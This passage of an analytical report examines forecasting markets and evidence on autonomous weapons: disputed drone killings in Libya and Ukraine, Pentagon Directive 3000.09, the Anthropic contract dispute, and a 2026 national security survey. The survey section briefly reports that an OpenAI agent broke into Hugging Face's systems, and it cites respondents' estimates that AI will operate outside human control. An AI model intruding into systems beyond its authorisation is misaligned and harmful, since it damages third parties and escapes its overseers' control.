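The pooled forecast is a weighted median, so it reaches 80 per cent once forecasters with half the weight answer 80 or more. If all six newcomers did so, earlier forecasters would have to supply only another 13 per cent of the weight. That is about a fifth of the earlier forecasters' weight, and with a median of 68 per cent, a fifth may well have been at 80 or above already, so the entire rise could have happened without anyone changing their mind.

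The median also depends partly on which forecasters happen to answer. With these weights, 59 forecasts carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. If individual answers were as scattered as on the assassination question, the median would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 7 percentage points. The 15-point gap between the expected 65 per cent and the actual 80 is large enough to suggest a real change, but this calculation treats forecasters as a random sample, and they choose which questions to answer.

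The best way to separate these explanations is to track the original 53 forecasters. If their median also rose, they had probably learned something or changed their reasoning, but if it stayed the same, the newcomers caused the rise. Timing also helps, because a jump within days of a major report is more likely to be a response to it than a slow climb over ten months. A real change in expectations should also show up in related forecasts, such as those about when armies will field the weapons.

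The published totals allow only one of these checks, a rough one on timing. The forecast of a US ban, for example, moved by 2 percentage points in one week of October 2025, a large change for a forecast of 5 per cent from 48 people. Newcomers and chance are enough to explain the changes in the slaughterbots forecast, so it is safer to read 68, 80 and 75 per cent as three noisy measurements of a probability around three-quarters than as a rise followed by a fall.

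Very small crowds can produce implausible forecasts. About six months before the deadline, eight traders on Manifold's *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?* put the chance of a treaty at 38 per cent. A "yes" required signatures from states with at least half the world's population, and the talks had not yet produced an agreement to write a treaty. With so few traders, a price can stay wrong because nobody corrects it.

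### A market that ends with the war

The Manifold market on drone swarms defines a swarm as five or more drones acting in concert, and only drones with rotors count. People may give the swarm instructions, but each drone has to act autonomously. The market resolves "yes" if reports converge on more than 1,000 soldiers killed.

Since the deadline is the end of the war, the forecast need not fall as time passes. Suppose that each year there is the same chance that the death toll from swarms will pass 1,000, and the same chance that the war will end. The forecast then stays constant until one of these happens. A forecast of 23 per cent means that the war is about 3.3 times as likely to end before the toll passes 1,000 as after. At 42 per cent, it is only 1.4 times as likely.

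Manifold had 13 traders on this market in September 2024, and only three more had joined by the time the estimate rose to 42 per cent. Two reports shortly before the later estimate could also have encouraged traders. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in the Russian defence industry told the state news agency TASS on 31 August 2025 that Russian forces had tested AI technology for drone swarms in combat. Ten days later, Firstpost (2025) reported that Ukraine had used three AI drones that decided for themselves when and how to attack. Three drones are too few to meet the market's definition, and neither report brought the death count close to 1,000.

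If credible estimates fall on both sides of 1,000, the market's author will resolve it as "N/A", which cancels the trades. The price therefore forecasts the outcome only for cases where the facts become clear. Someone who gives a clear "yes" a 20 per cent chance, a clear "no" 50 per cent and a dispute 30 per cent should pay 20 / 70, or 29 per cent. Reading that 29 per cent as the chance of a confirmed "yes" would overestimate it by almost half.

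### The alleged attack in Libya

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone with rotors. The UN *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) presented the Security Council with a report that mentioned the drone's use against retreating fighters in 2020. A press article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, quotes the important passages.

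According to the panel, the fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The word "or" leaves open which of the two attacked them, and "remotely" could mean a person was in control. The panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", but this does not establish that a drone chose a target in this attack. The panel did not say whether anyone was hurt.

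The manufacturer, STM, disputed that its drone had acted alone. Its chief executive said in 2021 that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He was describing the product's design, and he had a commercial reason to say this. His account also conflicts with the panel's description of the programming, and outsiders have no flight records from Libya that would settle the question.

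To prove that an autonomous weapon killed someone, an investigator would need to show that the weapon selected its target without human approval in that attack, and that its explosion or shot caused the death. A brochure can show only that the weapon has an autonomous mode. Flight logs, software from the wreckage and recordings of radio traffic would be much stronger evidence, but the army that launched the weapon or the one that recovered it usually holds them.

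### Reports from Ukraine in 2024 and 2026

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, publicly described a Ukrainian test held in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which AI was to find and attack any target in a given area. Human-piloted drones then inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

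Even on Kokhanovskyy's account, it is an inference that the autonomous drones killed the men, because soldiers were fighting over the town at the time and other weapons could have killed them before the piloted drones arrived. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, but that is only weak evidence against him, because Ukraine officially has no such weapons in service and supports human control at the United Nations. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones with little or no data link may leave behind no operator logs or video.

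The claim became firmer as others repeated it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) put the number of deaths at two and added "if true". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) had already called the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. In November, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) referred to "at least two combatants" and treated the deaths as established.

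All these accounts go back to Kokhanovskyy, so a forecaster should count them as one piece of evidence. If his claim is three times as likely to appear when such an attack took place as when it didn't, it triples the odds that it did. Treating four articles about his claim as four independent witnesses of the same quality would wrongly multiply the odds by 81.

The evidence is better for an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a petrol station and choose its own exact target there, probably propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

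Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper investigation that made the case public, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held images of the terrain and code showing which objects the system had learned to attack.

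The lack of an antenna is useful evidence because it is still visible after the explosion and makes approval by radio impossible. But a drone without an antenna could also be flying to fixed coordinates, as many older ones do. The code determines whether a drone picks a target or only navigates, and the public depends on Ukrainian officials for information about the code. Kramer reports that journalists photographed the computers in two other drones and that Nvidia identified the model. That confirms the hardware, which is also sold to students and hobbyists.

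| | Libya, 2020 | Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | UN panel | One drone manufacturer | Ukrainian investigators and officials |
| Evidence that the weapon chose its target | General description of its programming | The manufacturer's account | No antenna or radio signals; code in the computer |
| Deaths | Not stated | "A couple" of soldiers | Three civilians |
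| Link between weapon and deaths | None published | Bodies in the target area | Wreckage at the scene |

If the Ukrainian findings are correct, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon and it killed people, although it had not selected them as targets. Under the definition used here, it is enough that the drone itself selected the tanks. Some readers may still object that its operators chose the petrol station. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer quotes, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

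None of this would count as a "yes" on the questions in the first table. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia happened in a war, so they don't count towards the slaughterbots question. Those deaths also don't count towards the 1,000 soldiers, because the victims were civilians and the Molniya resembles a model aeroplane. The ten quadcopters at Chasiv Yar would qualify as a swarm if they acted in concert, but would add only a couple of deaths. The test also shows how late evidence can arrive. If Metaculus had asked whether any autonomous weapon would kill a soldier by the end of 2024, an administrator would probably have answered "no" in January 2025, about 17 months before Kokhanovskyy spoke.

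### The narrower question about generative AI

Manifold's question on generative AI has much more detailed rules. The system must identify a human target and carry out a lethal strike without a person giving the final command. A person may be watching, as long as the strike happens before that person intervenes. Confirmation must come from a defence ministry, a recognised international body, or investigations by at least two major news organisations.

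The rules also require a generative system, such as a large language model or a related model that processes images, and exclude ordinary image recognition. This requirement makes the question narrower than the others in this respect. It also makes the question harder to judge, because armies rarely publish their software's architecture. If the architecture is secret, the rules still require credible reports that describe the system as generative AI or as capable of complex semantic reasoning.

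The attack in Zaporizhzhia fails several of these tests. The drone was looking for propane tanks instead of people, it seems to have used ordinary image recognition, and it killed by accident, which the rules exclude separately. Kokhanovskyy's account of Chasiv Yar does not identify the type of AI and has no official confirmation.

The five traders' 11 per cent in March 2026 is therefore compatible with a much higher probability that some autonomous weapon has already killed someone. It is also out of date, because with a constant rate and no news, 11 per cent in mid-March would have fallen to about 1 per cent by 5 December. The forecast should be somewhat higher than that if a strike may already have happened and reporters could still confirm it before the end of the year.

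## When a G-20 country will field fully autonomous weapons

Metaculus asks forecasters when the first of the G-20's 19 member countries will "field" AI weapons that are "lethal" and "fully-autonomous", with "no human-in-the-loop". The question opened on 19 May 2025 and closes on 1 January 2050. A weapon can enter service long before it kills anyone, so a forecast about fielding can come true while investigators still disagree about whether such weapons have caused deaths.

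### Two readings from 2025

Two readings of the pooled forecast survive from 2025, each with 17 forecasters:

| Reading | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| August or November 2025 | 26 April 2029 | May 2031 | July 2037 |
| About 18 October 2025 | 9 March 2029 | April 2031 | June 2036 |

The October reading appears on the page for Anthony's question about AI companies' pledges, next to news stories from 17 and 18 October. The other reading is undated. It probably comes from August, which would mean the forecast had moved to an earlier date by October, but it could come from November, which would mean the forecast moved to a later date after October.

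The order matters little for the median. A month without the event should push the median back by about three weeks, which could explain most of a move from April to May 2031. The 13-month gap between the two 75th percentiles is too large to be explained by the passage of time, but a single new forecast could explain it because Metaculus weights the newest forecasts so heavily.

### From percentiles to yearly rates

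A yearly rate is often easier to judge than a percentile, because readers can compare it with what they expect of the next year or two. Let S be the chance that the event is still to come, which is 100 per cent minus the cumulative probability. If S falls from S₁ to S₂ over n years, the yearly rate during that time is

1 − (S₂ / S₁)^(1/n)

Between 26 April 2029 and May 2031, for example, S falls from 75 to 50 per cent in about 2.05 years. The rate is therefore 1 − (50 / 75)^(1/2.05), or 18 per cent. The whole reading with the May 2031 median converts as follows:

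| Period | S at the start and end | Length in years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 26 April 2029 | 100% to 75% | about 3.5 | 8% |
| Until May 2031 | 75% to 50% | 2.05 | 18% |
| Until July 2037 | 50% to 25% | 6.2 | 11% |
| Until January 2050 | 25% to 7.4% | 12.5 | 9% |

The first rate is 7.5 per cent if the reading comes from August. Some analysts instead use continuous rates, which are the natural logarithm of S₁ / S₂, divided by n. These are slightly higher, at about 8, 20, 11 and 10 per cent.

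The rate more than doubles in 2029 and then falls again, but perhaps none of the forecasters expects a dangerous two years followed by a calmer period. Suppose four-fifths of the weight belongs to people who think the rate is a constant 9 per cent a year, and one-fifth to people who are confident of a date within a year or so of mid-2030. Their pooled curve passes through all four published points. The temporary rise in the rate comes entirely from the confident fifth, and two forecasters with fairly recent forecasts would have that much weight. A crowd of 17 people who all expect a decisive change around 2030 could also produce the same four points.

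### The long right side and the median

Even if an event that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen in each new year, the gap between the median and the 75th percentile is 1.7 times the gap between the 25th percentile and the median. In this forecast the ratio is 3 rather than 1.7 because the yearly likelihood falls after 2031. If the event has not happened by then, the people who expected it early were wrong, and the rest of the curve mostly reflects the views of those who expected it late or never.

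The median date need not fall in the most likely year. With the rates in the table, the event has about a 7 per cent chance of happening in 2031 and about a 12 per cent chance of happening in 2030, the most likely year. The median is May 2031, but the chance of the event happening in that month is less than 1 per cent, so it is misleading to report that "forecasters predict autonomous weapons in May 2031".

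Both readings are also more than a year old. If nothing had counted as the event by 5 December 2026, and forecasters had learned nothing else, the median would have moved from May 2031 to about March 2032, and the middle half of the forecast would have run from autumn 2029 to summer 2038. But there was plenty of news in 2026, and some of it suggests that the event may already have happened.

### The title tested against real weapons

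The question's title alone doesn't settle what counts as a fully autonomous weapon, though detailed resolution criteria could settle most disputes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, provides one set of definitions to test the title against. Under the directive, a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank.

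The directive defines fielding broadly, as making a weapon available for operational use or placing it into such use. The definition includes prototypes and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments.

| Weapon | Selects its own target? | Can a person stop it? | Uses learned image recognition? | G-20 country with the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's gun against incoming missiles | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes | No | United States, since 1980 |
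| Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles and dives on radars | Yes, any radar that matches its list | No | No | China, India, South Korea and Turkey |
| Attack drone that homes in without a radio link | No, a pilot has chosen the target | Not after the link ends | Often | Russia |
| Molniya drone used at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 | Yes, according to Ukrainian officials | No | Apparently | Russia |

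Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air until it finds a target. Israel makes it but is not in the G-20, so Israel's own Harpies would not count, but those it exported to G-20 countries would. Ukraine is not a member either, so the test near Chasiv Yar that Kokhanovskyy described would not count, even if his account is accurate.

The most common of these weapons in Ukraine are drones that finish an attack without a link to their operator. Under the directive they are semi-autonomous, because the operator selects the target and the drone only homes in on it. They are also the easiest to misjudge, because a drone that flies its last kilometre alone looks fully autonomous on video.

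A weapon's classification can also change during a mission. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones, running the same software as at launch, now search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected.

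#### The case that it has already happened

By the Pentagon's definitions, a G-20 country first fielded fully autonomous weapons decades ago. The directive lists supervised systems that defend ships and bases, a category that includes guns like Phalanx, among the autonomous weapons that need no special review. Other weapons of the period also qualify. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) surveys existing systems, including air defences, robotic sentry guns and loitering weapons.

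The word "AI" in the title may exclude these older weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan and Badman, 2025) treats weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a separate class. Harpy compares radar signals with a stored list, which few people today would call AI. But Russia would still count under this narrower reading. According to Vision of Humanity, a website about research on peace and conflict, Russia has fielded fully autonomous combat drones and V2U loitering munitions, whose Nvidia chips let them identify targets without an operator.

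The drones without antennas at Zaporizhzhia are some physical evidence for this claim. Their makers may have considered them experimental, but under the directive's definition, a prototype in operational use is a fielded weapon.

#### The case that it has not

The question opened in 2025, so its author and forecasters must have had a narrower event in mind than the one that happened in 1980. The title says "fully-autonomous", and the crowd gave the event only about an 8 per cent chance in the first year. Manifold's question on generative AI has a similar but explicit exclusion, under which simple homing by heat, radar or GPS does not count.

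The evidence is too thin to state flatly that Russia has fielded such weapons. A chip in the wreckage shows what a drone could compute, but a munition that identifies targets may still need an operator to choose among them. At Zaporizhzhia, the operators had already chosen the petrol station as the target. About six drones in one group are also weak evidence that operational units have the weapon in regular service.

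Sari (2026) goes further, arguing that people and machines select targets in stages, gradually narrowing down a pool of candidates. On this view, even an autonomous weapon never fully automates the selection, because people have already set the area, the time and the criteria. Looking at the whole process is useful for Sari's subject, a commander's legal duty to verify targets. But it doesn't give forecasters a workable test, because no weapon could ever count as fully autonomous. The only sensible forecast would then be "never", and the 17 forecasters gave that a probability of at most 7.4 per cent.

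The case for "yes" is therefore stronger on autonomy than on fielding. An administrator would have good reason to leave the question open for now, and to resolve it as "yes" if more wreckage or captured orders showed that Russian units routinely used such drones. If the resolution were dated to July 2026, the event would fall in a period to which the crowd had given only a 5 to 7 per cent chance.

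### US policy in 2026

US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Tan, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

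In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed this review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). This could be because no proposed weapon had combined a high degree of autonomy with the potential to kill, or because any that did had received a waiver (Breaking Defense, 2023). Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision drafted in Congress, requires notice of such waivers. If the notices became public, they would help outsiders tell which explanation is correct.

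Tan found neither reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon by July 2026 nor a direct denial from the Pentagon. He says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce one. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive doesn't require this. It regulates weapons that attack without further input from an operator, and it exempts some of them from senior review. The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon, which is also true of Harpy.

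On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the order aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and set a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September. Gallego (2026), a Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. No revised text seems to have become public by early December.

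Congress was also working on rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but its draft also requires that operators can supervise these weapons, stop an attack and take manual control. If that becomes law, its effect on the forecast will depend on what "no human-in-the-loop" in the title means. If it means that nobody approves each attack, the date would hardly change, because a weapon that attacks without approval could still enter service. If it means that nobody can intervene, the United States would be very unlikely to field a weapon that qualifies.

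The Pentagon also plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners want it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. This official target is for a headquarters, and the command could meet it without fielding any autonomous weapons, because its mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons, which may be remotely controlled. But a four-star command with its own budget would make later fielding more likely.

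#### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, had supplied the Pentagon under a $200 million contract. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

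Courts disagreed about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. In August, a judge in Northern California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

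The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but not that such a weapon was close to service. A company's refusal can delay fielding only if the weapon needs that company's model and the military cannot replace it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of 11 September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The Molniya apparently found its target with a small commercial computer, far too weak to run a model like Claude. The refusal is therefore a poor reason to push a forecast back by years.

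American policy affects only part of the forecast, since any G-20 country could field a fully autonomous weapon. If the United States and three other countries each had an independent 2 per cent chance a year of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 8 per cent a year, which is the crowd's rate until 2029. A complete and effective American ban would lower it only to about 6 per cent.

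### Where the width comes from

The middle half of the forecast spans more than eight years. Better evidence about weapons would narrow that range only partly. The rest of the width depends on government decisions, the wording of the question, or how Metaculus collects and pools the answers.

#### Technology

One could isolate doubt about technology by asking the same people when a G-20 country would have the weapon in service if its government gave permission today. If the middle half of their answers spanned only two or three years, doubt about technology would explain little of the eight-year range. It probably explains only a small part by now. The attack on Zaporizhzhia suggests that drones can already pick a target on their own, so the remaining technical doubt is whether they do it reliably enough for an army to depend on them. Research can reduce that doubt, for example by measuring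 how often a drone attacks the wrong object under jamming, in bad weather or among decoys.

#### Policy

Policy probably accounts for more of the range's width. Asking a forecaster for two dates, one assuming that governments remove most restrictions and one assuming that they tighten them, would test this. Suppose a forecaster gives the permissive future a 60 per cent chance and the restrictive future 40 per cent. The forecaster puts the yearly chance that a G-20 country first fields these weapons at 25 per cent in the permissive future and 4 per cent in the restrictive one. The forecaster's 25th percentile is then 1.6 years away, the median 4.5 years and the 75th percentile 13 years.

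| What the forecaster knows | Median | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Policy still undecided | 4.5 years | 11 years |
| Governments are permissive | 2.4 years | 4 years |
| Governments are restrictive | 17 years | 27 years |

Learning which policy governments had chosen would narrow the range in one case and more than double it in the other. Better information can therefore widen the range. Research before the decision helps only a little, because the officials who will make it may not know what they will do. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) finds that a decade of international talks has made limited progress and that states are divided, so an early treaty is unlikely to settle the matter.

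#### Disagreement between forecasters

Only the forecasters' individual curves can show how much of the width is disagreement and how much is doubt that they share.

Research would reduce disagreement about facts if it answered the questions on which the forecasters differ. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on risks from AI. The same procedure could show whether the 17 forecasters would revise their dates more after a new Pentagon directive or after a second attack like the one on Zaporizhzhia. Some disagreements would remain, because people can accept the same facts and still judge governments differently.

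#### The meaning of the words

To test whether forecasters have different events in mind, a researcher could ask each of them whether Phalanx, Harpy, the V2U and the Molniya count as fully autonomous weapons, and then ask for a date. If those who count the Molniya give much earlier dates than those who don't, the range is partly due to different definitions. This is plausible, since even specialists struggle with the terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that a 2021 Pentagon memo applied principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term that no policy defined.

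An hour of careful drafting might remove most of this part of the width, which more research on weapons would not remove. The criteria could specify whether supervised weapons count, whether the weapon must be able to attack people, and how many units must have it. For cases the criteria don't cover, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group willing to investigate and give a subjective verdict. Forecasters would then have to predict the council's judgment too, but at least they would all be forecasting the same thing.

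#### The chance that it never happens

The 7.4 per cent beyond January 2050 covers both later dates and "never". Extending the question to 2100 would largely separate the two. If the yearly rate stayed at 9 per cent after 2050, less than 0.1 per cent would remain by 2100. A larger remainder would reflect a lower rate or doubt that the event will ever happen.

This doubt has a modest effect on the published range. If 5 of the 7.4 percentage points represent "never", leaving them out moves the 75th percentile 15 months earlier and the median 3 months earlier. Research cannot prove that no G-20 country will ever field fully autonomous weapons, but a ban that major powers signed and allowed inspectors to verify would be evidence of that.

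#### The platform

Under Metaculus' weighting, the 17 forecasts carry about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones. By default, the site also keeps a forecast from the opening day active until November 2027. The pooled date in December 2026 could therefore still reflect forecasts made before the V2U reports, the attack on Zaporizhzhia and the order to revise Directive 3000.09.

Metaculus could measure these effects by recalculating the forecast from the same answers. Dropping answers older than six months would show how much stale opinions affect the forecast, and weighting all answers equally would show how much the newest ones do. Averaging the forecasters' percentiles instead of their probabilities would show how much of the range's width comes from the pooling rule. Recruiting a few hundred more forecasters would make the range steadier from month to month, but could widen it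 if the newcomers disagreed more than the first 17 did.

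## The 2026 survey of US national security practitioners

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed people who work in US national security about AI. IST had earlier worked with Metaculus on the forecasts that Wehsener and colleagues described. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 respondents. Two of its four authors work at IST and two at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast. The respondents gave dates for human-level AI and for superintelligence, but IST did not ask them when any weapon would enter service.

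### Who answered, and when

IST sent 350 invitations and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. It found people through professional networks and suggestions from other participants. Of the 111 who completed the survey, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, and about half of those had worked at the Pentagon. The group included retired generals and former under secretaries. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered each participant 150 dollars. Sixteen answered in an interview, where people may give more socially acceptable answers.

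In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired general write that they chose the sample size so that the group would not be "overly biased in either direction". But a larger sample reduces only chance error, not the bias that arises when people who reply differ from those who don't. Of those who replied, 87 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. If everyone who did not reply would have put the chance below 10 per cent, the share among all 350 people invited would be 28 per cent. If they would all have put it at 10 per cent or higher, the share would be 96 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely, but inviting more people would narrow the range only if a larger share replied. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue.

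Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of AI, as both a funder and a partner. In the same month, October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Nothing suggests that the funder altered any answers, and IST's policy makes the authors alone responsible for the analysis. But a funder's interests can influence which questions a survey includes, and this survey has far more questions about catastrophe than about when weapons will enter service.

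The survey opened just after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos and closed days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Several respondents wrote that they had moved their forecasts to earlier dates in recent months, so answers from April and July may not be comparable.

A career in security doesn't guarantee good forecasts of AI either. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. IST's respondents may likewise know more than outsiders about how the Pentagon buys software, but no more about when AI will reach human level.

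### From three years to a curve

For each date question, respondents gave a P10, a P50 and a P90 year. The team turned each person's answers into a split-normal curve, which joins halves of two bell curves at the P50. The halves can have different widths, so the curve can represent more uncertainty about late dates than about early ones.

To pool the curves, a computer picked a respondent at random from the full group each time, drew a year from that person's curve, and repeated this many times. It rejected any year before 2026 and drew again. Apart from these rejections, the method gives the same result as averaging all respondents' probabilities for each date.

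In the appendix's example, a respondent has a P10 of 2028, a P50 of 2032 and a P90 of 2050. On a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so the early half of the curve has a standard deviation of 4 / 1.28 = 3.1 years and the late half has one of 18 / 1.28 = 14 years. 2.7 per cent of the probability falls before 2026, and rejecting those draws moves the median about six months later.

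The respondent's answers leave a 10 per cent chance of a date after 2050, but how that 10 per cent is spread over later years depends on the assumed curve. The table compares the late half of the bell curve with two alternatives that have the same P50 and P90. One assumes that, in each year after 2032, a capability that hasn't yet arrived has a constant 8.6 per cent chance of arriving. The other is a bell curve for the logarithm of the time since 2026, which treats each doubling of the wait as an equal step. The figures ignore the small correction for years before 2026.

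| Shape after 2032 | 75th percentile | P95 | P99 | Chance of a date after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, as in the survey | 2041.5 | 2055.1 | 2064.7 | less than 1 in a million |
| Constant yearly rate | 2039.8 | 2057.8 | 2075.8 | about 1 in 900 |
| Bell curve for the logarithm of time | 2038.4 | 2061.6 | 2100.3 | about 1 in 100 |

The 75th percentiles differ by three years and the 99th percentiles by 36. A respondent who thinks human-level AI will either come soon or prove extremely hard would probably reject the first curve, because it practically rules out a wait until the next century. It also assigns no probability to human-level AI never arriving. Because the pooled curve depends on such assumptions, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present it as a complement to the raw answers.

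The result also depends on how the two halves of the curve are joined. The calculation above gives each half 50 per cent of the probability, which preserves all three of the respondent's answers but makes the curve drop suddenly at 2032, from 12.8 to 2.8 per cent a year. The standard split-normal curve avoids the drop by giving the wider half more probability. With the same two standard deviations, it would give an 18 per cent chance of a date before 2032, although the respondent said 50. The survey's description of the curve as "centered on" the P50 fits either version.

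### Dates for human-level AI and superintelligence

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) defined human-level AI as a system with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for its arrival was 2032. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives a median 90th-percentile estimate (P90) of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition and gives much later medians than 2032, with 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

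Sixty-three per cent of the best guesses were for 2032 or earlier, and 80 per cent were for 2035 or earlier. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities that human-level AI will arrive by those years. If every respondent had given 2035 as the even-chance year, 100 per cent of the best guesses would fall by 2035, but respondents would still see only a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by then.

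Some respondents objected to the question itself. One wrote that human-level AI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment.

The median forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains, was 2038, six years after the median for human-level AI. The median gap between each respondent's two dates was five years. Both figures can be right because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Suppose three people expect human-level AI in 2030, 2032 and 2040, and superintelligence in 2035, 2038 and 2043. The medians are 2032 and 2038, but the three gaps are 5, 6 and 3 years, with a median of 5.

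Twenty respondents said that the second step would never happen. In calculating the median, "never" ranks after every date, so it shifts the median no further than an answer of 2039 does. If more than half the group said "never", the median would also be "never", as it was in 1964 forecasts of a military force on the Moon.

Leaving these answers out can make a date look much firmer than it is. If all 111 people answered, 91 gave a date, and the median of those dates is the 46th earliest. The median of all 111 answers is the 56th. So if 2038 is the median of the dates alone, perhaps only 41 per cent of the group expected superintelligence by then, and the median for everyone could be several years later.

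Another published figure suggests that IST left out the "never" answers at least once. IST reports that 81 per cent expected superintelligence within ten years of human-level AI. But 20 of the 111 people answered "never", so at most 82 per cent can have given a date. Either IST calculated the 81 per cent without those 20 people, or almost everyone who gave a date expected a gap of ten years or less.

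### Percentiles in an impossible order

Seventeen respondents gave percentiles that contradicted each other. For example, a P10 of 2034 with a P50 of 2032 would mean a 50 per cent chance by 2032 but only a 10 per cent chance by 2034. The team kept their P50s and excluded their P10s and P90s, so the pooled curve represents fewer people than the medians do.

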